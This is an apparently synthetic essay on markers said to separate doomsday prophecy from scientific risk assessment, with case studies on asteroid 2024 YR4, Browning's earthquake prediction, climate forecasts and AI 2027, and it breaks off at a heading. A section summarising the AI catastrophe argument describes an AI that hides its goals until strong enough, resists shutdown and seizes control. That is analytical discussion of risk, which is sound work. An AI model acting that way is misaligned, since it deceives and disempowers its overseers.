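# Features said to distinguish doomsday prophecy from scientific risk assessment

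## Prophecy, risk assessment and what a marker can show

A doomsday prophecy is a claim, based on revelation, scripture, special insight or a supposed law of history, that the world or the present order will end. A scientific risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, in which the assessors state their method, data and uncertainty so that others can check them. The two differ in their grounds but can have the same content. For example, a preacher and an epidemiologist may both warn that a plague will kill a third of humanity.

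The grounds for a doomsday claim are often private, technical or mixed, so people look for outward signs of them. A marker is a feature of a claim, or of the people making it, that supposedly shows whether the claim is prophecy or risk assessment. Five come up repeatedly: whether the claim has a fixed date or a probability, whether it is conditional on what people do, whether anyone can check its causal story in advance, whether people believe it because of one gifted person or because of institutions with rules and review, and whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. Much of the current argument over these markers concerns AI. Critics call people who warn of an AI catastrophe prophets, and those people reply that they are assessing a risk.

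### Doomsday prophecy

Scholars of religion mostly study doomsday prophecy under the heading of millennialism, named after Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation. Hughes's 2008 chapter *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* draws on the political scientist Michael Barkun and the historian Norman Cohn to define millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer who casts down the evil and raises up the righteous.

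Cohn, who studied medieval sects, had a narrower definition, in which believers expect a change that is collective (the faithful enjoy it as a group), this-worldly (it happens on earth), imminent, total and supernatural. Most of the scholars in three books, including a collection edited by Barkun, start from this definition, according to Zitrin's review of the books, *Millenarianism and Violence* (1998).

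Later writers loosened this definition. Catherine Wessinger's version allows salvation in heaven as well as on earth and includes "secular" cases such as groups that await rescue by extraterrestrials, according to CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements. Barkun's collection has an essay on Earth First!, a radical environmentalist group. Hughes goes further and includes revolutionary socialism and fascism, whose followers appealed to science or the nation where earlier movements had appealed to prophecy. Zitrin was unconvinced and recommended keeping closer to Cohn's supernatural element, partly because a secular movement can revise its doctrine without reinterpreting a faith.

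Doomsday prophecy is a wider category than Cohn's millennialism. It includes prophecies based on supposed laws of history as well as on gods, and prophecies of an end with no paradise after it.

### Scientific risk assessment

Risk analysts start from a hazard, a possible source of harm such as an asteroid, a virus or a weapon. They estimate the probability that it strikes and the severity of the consequences, and multiply the two. A 1% chance of an event that would kill a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths, and so does a 0.01% chance of one that would kill 100 million. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) uses this definition of risk. It reviews 67 published estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, of the likelihood of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a comparable catastrophe.

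Some of these probabilities are frequencies. Geologists can count past supervolcanic eruptions and derive a yearly rate. Where there are no past events to count, the probability is a degree of belief. The safeguard, as Beard and colleagues explain, is that the analyst has to give reasons that others can challenge. Analysts can also break the path to an unprecedented event into steps and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war this way, using a sequence of four events in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

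Scientific risk assessments can still disagree widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Fouchier, estimated the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. They used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in the laboratory and biosecurity then fails, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million. A reader can compare the two calculations and find which inputs differ, which isn't possible with a prophecy based on a vision.

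Beard and colleagues also complain that researchers on existential risk keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. So showing that a warning is not prophecy does not show that it is a good estimate.

### Who proposed markers, and why

Hughes was sympathetic to the field. He was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and his chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for people who take such risks seriously. Researchers had already found that cultural outlook affects how people see handguns, nuclear power or genetically modified food. Hughes thought that a deeper set of biases takes over when people contemplate a threat to the whole species, and that the history of millennialism is the place to learn about them.

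In Hughes's account, the biases run in both directions. His abstract mentions over-estimating and under-estimating catastrophic risks, and fatalistic or inappropriate stances toward reducing them. The biases therefore affect technological utopians who cannot imagine things going badly as well as prophets of doom. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia account of research by the psychologist Matthew Billet, gives some survey evidence on fatalism. It reports that people who believed divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. This is a correlation and concerns belief in divine control, so it only indirectly supports what Hughes says about secular movements. Hughes's aim was to rescue the grounded assessments by separating them from what he called their "psycho-cultural baggage".

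Others use the resemblance to dismiss warnings about AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out six stages of the millenarian story: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, an intervention, and a utopia. Thelot fits talk about AI to these stages and concludes that the warnings are less a matter for policy than an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But asteroid defence fits the same plot, and Thelot's own example of a secular intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers do track asteroids and calculate their orbits, so a warning can fit the plot and still rest on scientific evidence.

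*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that a student of philosophy and religion posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, more carefully compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. The student places the AI researchers closer to the evangelicals, arguing that they have no concrete data set, that their field has a poor forecasting record, and that they expect a sudden break with observable history. The student also calls theories of the "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, unfalsifiable. The student is 95% sure that the parallel is real and should lower the credibility of AI warnings at least somewhat, but is unsure by how much.

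### How much a marker is worth

"By how much" has an exact form. Bayes' rule is the theorem in probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let *U* mean that a warning is unreliable, *R* that it is reliable, and *M* that it has a certain marker. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(U \mid M)}{P(R \mid M)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(M \mid U)}{P(M \mid R)}$$

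The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the marker turns up in unreliable warnings than in reliable ones. If it turns up in 80% of unreliable warnings and 20% of reliable ones, the ratio is 4. Someone who began at even odds should then move to 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the warning is unreliable. Someone who had good reason to trust the source, and began at odds of 1 to 9 that the warning was unreliable, should move to 4 to 9. That is a probability of about 31%, so this person should still think the warning is probably reliable.

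The absence of the marker is also evidence. In the same example, 20% of unreliable warnings and 80% of reliable ones lack it, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers even odds that a warning is unreliable to 1 to 4.

A feature that appears equally often in doomsday prophecies and scientific risk assessments has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help tell them apart, however striking it looks. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of the book *Apocalypse without God*, gives a good example. When George W. Bush announced strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he spoke of terrorists who might "burrow deeper into caves". The political theorist Alison McQueen heard a coded reference to Revelation, where the unrighteous hide from God's wrath. But a president with no interest in Revelation would also mention caves if he expected the enemy to hide in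 them. The plot of threat and last-minute rescue is a weak marker for the same reason, because it also fits asteroid risk well.

Several markers together can be strong evidence, though usually weaker than they look. Two independent markers with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the odds that a warning is unreliable from even to 16 to 1, or 94%. But markers of prophecy are unlikely to be independent. A leader who claims a revelation may well also name the day and refuse to hear objections, so the later features partly repeat the evidence from the first. If, among warnings that already have the first marker, the second appears in 90% of the unreliable ones and 60% of the reliable ones, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, and they reach 6 to 1, or 86%.

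All these percentages are invented. Neither Thelot nor the student supplies real ones, and finding them would take a sample of past warnings sorted into reliable and unreliable without using the marker.

### Form and truth

An unreliable warning can also be true. Suppose a reliable warning of some disaster would justify a probability of 10%, and having no warning would justify 1%. If a warning is 80% likely to be unreliable, and an unreliable warning carries no information, the probability should be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. A warning's bad form is therefore a reason to lower the estimate towards 1%, but not below it. To argue for a probability below 1%, a critic needs evidence about the disaster itself.

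Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over a related question, known as the demarcation problem, of how to tell science from pseudoscience, meaning doctrines whose promoters offer them as reliable knowledge when they are not. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it, a criterion called falsifiability. He also held that science makes conditional predictions and that unconditional ones are prophecy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, Einstein impressed him by taking a risk. General relativity implied that light bends near the sun, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 would have refuted the theory if they had shown otherwise. Popper was much less impressed by the psychologist Alfred Adler, who confidently explained the case of a child he had never seen. Popper wanted people to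 agree in advance which observations would count as a refutation.

Falsifiability is too weak a test of which claims deserve belief. Astrology is falsifiable, and it failed when researchers tested it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), found it "rather stunning" that on Popper's criterion a theory could be scientific with no evidence in its favour, and pseudoscientific even with all the evidence in its favour. Applied strictly, the criterion also rules out good science, because good scientists do not drop a theory at the first contrary result. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and looked for another cause, which led them to Neptune.

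In 1983 Larry Laudan argued that the attempt to separate science from pseudoscience had failed. No proposed criterion gave necessary and sufficient conditions for being scientific, he said, and the activities people call scientific are too varied for any criterion ever to do so. He called "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us". In the 1960s Judith Shklar and Hans Blumenberg had made a similar complaint about calling modern political ideas apocalyptic. They said the label blurred real differences, and Blumenberg thought people used it mainly as a weapon.

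Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, accepts that no such set of conditions exists but argues that this matters little. Most games have a winner and solitaire does not, but nobody concludes that the word "game" is meaningless. Pigliucci likewise treats science as a cluster of overlapping features, and places fields by degree on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. String theory ranks high on theoretical soundness and low on empirical support, and astrology ranks low on both.

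Other philosophers have drawn up checklists. Sven Ove Hansson's has seven items, three of which are close to markers of prophecy: belief in a person with a special ability to judge what is true, unwillingness to test, and disregard of refuting information. Angelo Fasce gathered 70 criteria from 21 published lists. Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto proposed weighting the criteria and adding up the weights, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a principled way to set them. Bayes' rule offers one in principle. If the markers are independent, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add, so each marker's proper weight is the logarithm of its ratio. Estimating these ratios requires known cases. Philosophers and scientists have such cases for pseudoscience, because they largely agree on which doctrines qualify, but there are no recorded cases of a correct warning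 of human extinction, because no one could have survived to record one.

### The AI catastrophe argument

The AI catastrophe argument is the argument that AI more capable than people could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they will succeed if they keep going. In many versions AI hastens this by improving itself.
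2. Developers have no dependable way to give such a system exactly the goals they intend, so it may well end up with others.
3. Whatever its goals are, it will do better at them with more resources and without anyone able to switch it off. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's example is a machine built to make paperclips that uses up everything on Earth, people included.
4. A system much cleverer than its overseers could behave well until it was strong enough, and then get its way by persuasion, hacking or force.
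5. Humanity would then lose control of its future for good, and might die out.

A sceptic can dispute any of these steps separately. Present methods may not lead to superintelligence, trained systems may not have goals stable enough for step 3 to apply, or intelligence may give less power in the physical world than step 4 assumes. These are disputes about engineering and strategy, and the argument's resemblance to Revelation does not settle any of them.

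The resemblance is also looser than critics suggest. Thelot describes the expected cataclysm as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", but no paradise follows the cataclysm in the five steps. Thelot finds one by combining the views of two camps. The "prophecy" stage comes from optimists' promise that AI will free people from their bodies, while the stage at which survival is at stake comes from pessimists' fears. Many people who warn about AI also hope for great benefits from it, but only if the catastrophe is avoided.

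The student's point about a sudden break with history is harder to dismiss. Blumenberg wrote that in an eschatology (a doctrine of the last things), an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extrapolate from something already present in history. Some scholars reject this distinction. If it holds, the AI argument is a form of extrapolation, even though the result might be abrupt, because the cause it describes is a product that companies are trying to build.

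People who accept all five steps can still differ enormously in how sure they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat human extinction as all but certain once anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over the next hundred years in *The Precipice*, against about 0.1% for climate change. (It is this ranking that *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* disputes.)

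The two positions can't be compared directly, because Ord's figure includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century. If that chance were one half, his 10% overall would mean 20% given that somebody does. The remaining gap, from 20% to near certainty, comes from steps 2 to 4, and it requires less disagreement about them than one might expect. Three steps at 97% each multiply to 91%, and three at 60% each multiply to 22%. A critic who distrusts near-certainty has found a possible marker in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, but not in Ord's.

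## Fixed dates and probabilities

In its common form, this marker is that prophets give dates, while scientists give probabilities. Critics who compare people such as Ord, Yudkowsky and Soares with prophets usually have in mind someone like Harold Camping, the American radio preacher who announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. None of the three names a year for the catastrophe he warns about. Ord gives a 10% probability over a century. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict but the timing is hard, so they are nearly certain of the catastrophe but don't give a date, though Yudkowsky did publish dated forecasts when he was younger.

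A claim can have both a fixed date and a probability, or neither. Camping gave a date and was certain of it. An astronomer who estimates a 3% chance that an asteroid will hit on a particular day gives both. Ord gives a probability spread over many possible dates. Other warnings have no date, and these are as common in religion as elsewhere. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or the hour. Christians regularly quote this verse against people like Camping.

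These claims differ in how much the claimant risks. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability *p* of happening by some date, and a rival gives it probability *q*. If the date passes quietly, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the forecaster is right, rather than the rival, by

$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Camping gave his prediction a probability of 1, so the odds that he was right fell to zero on 22 May. If an astronomer said 3% and a rival said 0%, a miss multiplies the astronomer's odds against the rival by 0.97, so it is almost no evidence against the astronomer. Ord's 10%, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.1% a year, so a quiet year is very little evidence about his estimate. An undated warning has no day on which it fails. By Popper's standard, Camping did better than any of the others because he specified in advance what would refute him.

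### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region. Astronomers soon calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning memo on 29 January 2025, after the probability had passed 1%, and NASA's estimate later reached 3.1%, as SpaceDaily reported. The European Space Agency (ESA)'s estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February. That was a record for an asteroid of more than 30 metres, according to ESA (2025), just above the 2.7% astronomers briefly gave the much larger Apophis in 2004.

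The scare ended within a week. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the impact probability on 19 February, and further observations cut it to 0.001% by 25 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a probability of 0.004%.

The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the lunar surface by 21,200 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) estimates its diameter at about 61 metres and reports that the new observations rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

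Astronomers could name the day the asteroid might hit Earth long before they could tell whether it would. Earth passes the place where the two orbits come close at about the same time each year, and the asteroid returns roughly every four years. To get the probability, astronomers calculated what share of the orbits that fitted the observations ended in an impact.

The same calculation explains why the probability rose at first. If the asteroid's possible positions on that day form a strip 100 Earth diameters long, all equally likely, and Earth is somewhere on it, the chance of impact is about 1%. Better observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 33 Earth diameters with Earth still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Usually the strip eventually shrinks until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. While the probability was still climbing, SpaceDaily quoted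 an expert who said to expect a further rise and then a rapid fall to zero.

Astronomers may expect the figure to rise and still have no reason to raise it at once, because a small chance of a large fall can offset a large chance of a small rise. Suppose the present figure is 2%, and the next observation has an 80% chance of raising it to 2.5% and a 20% chance of cutting it to zero. The average of the possible new figures, weighted by their chances, is 0.8 × 2.5%, which is still 2%.

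The 3% was a good estimate when experts made it. Two agencies calculated it separately and got similar results, 2.8% and 3.1%. The episode superficially resembles a failed prophecy because experts named a day, newspapers published alarming reports, and the experts withdrew the warning years before that day.

### Iben Browning's earthquake

Iben Browning, a business consultant from New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology, also attached a probability to a date. He said there was a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993), a report for the US Geological Survey (USGS), describes the episode.

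Browning's claim was respectable in form. The Seismological Society of America defined an earthquake prediction as a statement of the time, place, magnitude and probability of an expected earthquake, and Browning supplied all four, though never in a formal presentation. He disliked the word "prediction", which he associated with reading tea leaves, and preferred "projection", by which he meant calculating when an event would occur. The place was not absurd either, since three of the largest earthquakes ever known in the interior of a continent struck New Madrid in the winter of 1811–12.

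Seismologists also had a figure of about 50% for the region, which was the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more over the next 15 to 30 years. If that risk is the same every day, the chance in any given five days is between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,200. By the seismologists' estimate, Browning's figure for his five days was therefore about 800 to 1,600 times too high.

To justify such a jump, Browning needed a strong reason to single out those days, and he offered the tides. The Sun and Moon pull on solid rock as well as on the sea, and he believed that an unusually high tide could set off a fault that was already close to slipping. The idea was reasonable, and seismologists had been testing versions of it since the nineteenth century, but the most careful studies had found no meaningful correlation between tides and earthquakes.

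The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of earth scientists who advise the USGS, at first declined to review Browning's prediction, as it had most of the 300 or so others received since 1977. As publicity grew, the USGS asked for a full evaluation in September 1990. The reviewers recalculated the tides by Browning's own method. The tidal load he was worried about was only 1.006 times that of a peak in December 1982 and slightly smaller than one in December 1964, and neither peak had coincided with a significant earthquake. The extra stress was smaller than that often caused by ordinary changes in air pressure. Browning also attributed the earthquakes of 1811–12 to a 179-year tidal cycle, but they had begun before the cycle peaked. In October the council concluded that the prediction had no scientific basis, according to LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*.

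Many people ignored the council. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's pupils at home on 3 December, and about 30 broadcasting vans went to New Madrid to cover the predicted earthquake, which did not occur.

The quiet day did not strictly refute Browning, because a 50% forecast allows for a miss. It only halved the odds that he was right rather than a rival who gave the earthquake almost no chance. He was less careful in other forecasts. He gave roughly even odds to large earthquakes in Tokyo and on California's Hayward fault, and a supporter, David Stewart, reported an 87% chance that at least one of the three would happen. That figure is 1 − 0.5³, which is correct only if the three earthquakes are independent, but Browning thought the same tide would trigger them all. Stewart also reported that Browning was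 "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north at about that time. That forecast failed, since no earthquake as large as magnitude 6 occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

The USGS now distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction specifies the date and time, location and magnitude of an earthquake, and the agency says that nobody has ever successfully predicted a major one. A forecast gives the probability of an earthquake in an area over a period, often decades. By these definitions, Browning made a prediction and attached a probability to it. The distinction makes sense for earthquakes because scientists do not know enough about faults to assign such a high probability to a few days. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by using orbital mechanics.

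### Seventy-nine climate forecasts

Certainty about a date may still be a useful marker, and there is one attempt to count how often it appears. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, summarised the results in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Of the 79 forecasts they found, 48 (61%) had dates that passed uneventfully by the end of 2020. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists.

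More than half of the non-scientists' forecasts left out uncertainty, compared with 19% of the scientists', so the omission was at least 2.6 times as common among non-scientists. This is roughly a likelihood ratio, and it makes the omission moderately good evidence that a non-scientist made the forecast. The omission is much weaker evidence that a forecast is unreliable, because the scientists also predicted catastrophes, and none of the forecasts whose dates have passed came true. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist and professor at Stanford, was one of the worst offenders in the sample and described some of his predictions of environmental collapse as near certain.

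The dates also kept moving. The 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 made afterwards put it 21 years ahead. If these forecasters had been tracking a real approaching event, the later ones should have been closer to it. Twenty years is also a convenient distance, near enough to alarm people and far enough that few will remember to check. (An average can hide a lot, though. Different people made these forecasts, about different catastrophes, so the steady figure doesn't show that any one of them kept postponing the same event. The summary does name one person who did, the then Prince Charles, who repeated his warning of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" with a new deadline when the old one ran out.)

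The 48 failures are not the failure rate of climate science, because Rode and Fischbeck picked forecasts for their apocalyptic content, which excluded ordinary projections of temperature or sea level. The study also could not have been done if civilisation had collapsed. As Rode put it, truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". The expired forecasts also tend to be short-range, since those that looked further ahead have not yet reached their dates. At most 11 of the 48 date from before 2000, so at least 37 were made later and had expired by the end of 2020, a span of about 20 years or less.

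Fischbeck thinks much of the underlying climate science is solid. In his view, the weak point is often the prediction of how a climate event will affect people, who can adapt. Sea level can rise as predicted without causing the apocalyptic flooding that a forecaster said would follow.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty tended to have more search results. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. If so, anyone who judges a field by its best-known warnings will think its members are more certain than they are.

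### The year in *AI 2027*

The best-known dated warning about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems learn to do AI research, improve rapidly during 2027, and end up far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the developers slow down and humans stay in control. In the other, they keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

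When work on *AI 2027* began in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach human level. By the time it was published, his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, says the team kept the year in the title partly because it would have been annoying to change. Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought there was about a one in five chance of things going that fast.

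The most likely year for an event (the mode) can be well before the median year when the probability has a long tail of later years. Suppose someone gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 45% later or never. This person can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of it. The median year is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

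The forecasts behind *AI 2027* spread probability over many dates, and its authors chose one of those dates for their story. A note in it gives their forecasts for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Their modes ranged from 2027 to 2028 and their medians from 2028 to 2030. Eli Lifland, the second author, had a median of 2031 for human-level AI.

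A story also needs details, and every detail makes it less likely to be exactly right. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They had to give the AIs particular goals, and he recalled thinking that the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They also couldn't just choose the likeliest event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%, so a story that chose the likeliest event every month would leave out something that probably happens.

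Many readers took it as a date. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that he had read the paper, so the misreadings had some chance to matter. When the authors published a new forecasting model, *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Even in the bad ending, humanity survives until 2030. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that the authors were never confident of any particular year, and complains that several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings, which exaggerates the change. (The authors have since revised their forecasts several times.)

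I don't think the newspapers deserve all the blame.

AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" in the foreword, but its title gives a year without a probability. The median estimates are in notes and supplements, and a paragraph added to the foreword in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the modal (single most likely) year. Classing the scenario with Harold Camping's Judgment Day prophecy is a mistake because it treats the year in the title as the whole forecast.

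### Numbers without a method

A predicted year is easy to misread, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a probability of catastrophe would be no improvement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from a set of similar past cases (a reference class), as insurers do for car accidents, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgement. No past cases are much like extinction by AI, and no theory yields a number for it, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

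Narayanan and Kapoor then ask why anyone should trust the judgement. They point to a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', whereas the estimates ESA and NASA made from telescope data differed by only about a tenth.

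A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show who is right, because skill at judging elections may not carry over to very rare events, where skill is hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, that outcome was only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's.

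Alexander had defended such numbers against the general objection a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), and his arguments also apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argued that people need some way to say how likely they think a one-off event is, and "5%" does this better than "fairly unlikely", which one listener may hear as 30% and another as 1%. Giving a probability also doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known to be bent when nobody knows which way. And some forecasters have no formula for the probabilities they give to one-off political events but are still well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

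Both sides are right about much of this, partly because they have different uses for probabilities in mind. Alexander defends them as a way for people to say what they think. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about governments, which they believe owe citizens reasons that a reasonable sceptic could accept before imposing costly restrictions. Saying "My considered judgement is 10%" is meaningful, but it is a poor reason to restrict somebody else's business. Ord seems to view his own figures in this modest way. He says they could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, which makes his 10% for AI a range from about 3% to 30%.

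Browning's 50% forecast gave him an excuse that Camping didn't have, because after a quiet day he could say that the other, equally likely outcome had occurred. But it also let anyone compare his figure with the seismologists' and see that he needed a reason strong enough to multiply the odds by a thousand or so. He gave a reason that the reviewers could check, and it failed. With AI extinction, the comparison figure is itself a matter of judgement, so a number on its own reveals much less about how strong a reason the forecaster needs.

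Governments still have to decide whether to act, and doing nothing also relies on a judgment about the size of the risk. But they don't always need an exact probability. If a precaution would remove the risk entirely and costs a thousandth of what the catastrophe would, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 0.1%, and both medians in the tournament are above that. If it costs a hundredth, the threshold is 1%, which lies between the experts' median and the superforecasters', so the choice depends on a disagreement that nobody knows how to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, including those that would help even if the risk were negligible.

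## Conditional and unconditional claims

A conditional claim has the form "if X happens, Y will follow", while an unconditional claim has the form "Y will happen", whatever anyone does. Popper thought that conditional claims were typical of science and unconditional ones of prophecy. People cause the dangers of famine, climate change and AI and can respond to warnings about them, so a forecaster can leave that response open or assume it. The scientists who assessed Browning's earthquake forecast did not have to consider how people in Missouri would respond, because nobody could have stopped an earthquake.

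### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper drew the distinction while attacking historicism, the doctrine that history has laws social scientists can use to predict the future. His main target was Marxism. If the revolution is inevitable, politics can only lessen what Marx called its "birth pangs", and Popper thought this view could lead to totalitarian government.

Some of historicism's appeal comes from the idea that a science of society could predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses, long in advance and without conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper replied that astronomers can make these unconditional predictions only by combining conditional laws with observations. Under these laws, bodies with certain masses, positions and speeds will follow certain paths, and observations show that the Sun, Earth and Moon meet those conditions.

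Conditions might change before the predicted day arrives. Popper held that long-range prediction works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is isolated because immense empty space separates it from other stars. It is stationary because its parts and their arrangement barely change, and recurrent because the same configurations repeat. Such systems are rare even in nature, and a modern society is nothing like one, because new technologies and institutions keep changing it and its revolutions don't repeat.

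He also argued that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so nobody can safely extend a trend without knowing those conditions. He further argued that history depends heavily on what people discover. Nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without already having made it, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on it.

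The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and that Marx did not confuse trends with laws as Popper alleged. The argument from discovery also rules out fewer forecasts than it seems to. A demographer cannot foresee a cure for ageing but can forecast fairly well how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2040, because all of them are already middle-aged. Popper gives good reasons against certainty about the distant future of a society, but a forecaster who gives an outcome an 80% probability, leaving 20% for surprises, can accept all of them.

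### Projections and predictions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a similar distinction. It defines a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually develop from its present state, usually over a season or a few years. A projection is an estimate of how the climate would respond if emissions followed a particular scenario. In the panel's 2021 report, the best estimates of warming by the end of the century range from 1.4°C in the lowest-emissions scenario to 4.4°C in the highest. The panel does not say how likely each scenario is.

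Climate projections separate uncertainty about physics from uncertainty about politics. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy attributes half of the uncertainty in an older projection of two to six degrees to not knowing what people will do about emissions. A government choosing a climate policy needs to see the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because its own decision is part of the political one. But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so she has to assign a probability to each scenario and combine them, which the panel doesn't do for her.

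Conditions also get lost when people repeat a projection. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote in the *New Yorker* that people under 30 were almost certain to see the radical destabilisation of life on Earth. According to the HandWiki encyclopedia entry *Climate Apocalypse* (2022), critics accused him of calling such a future inevitable when the science showed only that it was possible.

### Nineveh and *The Population Bomb*

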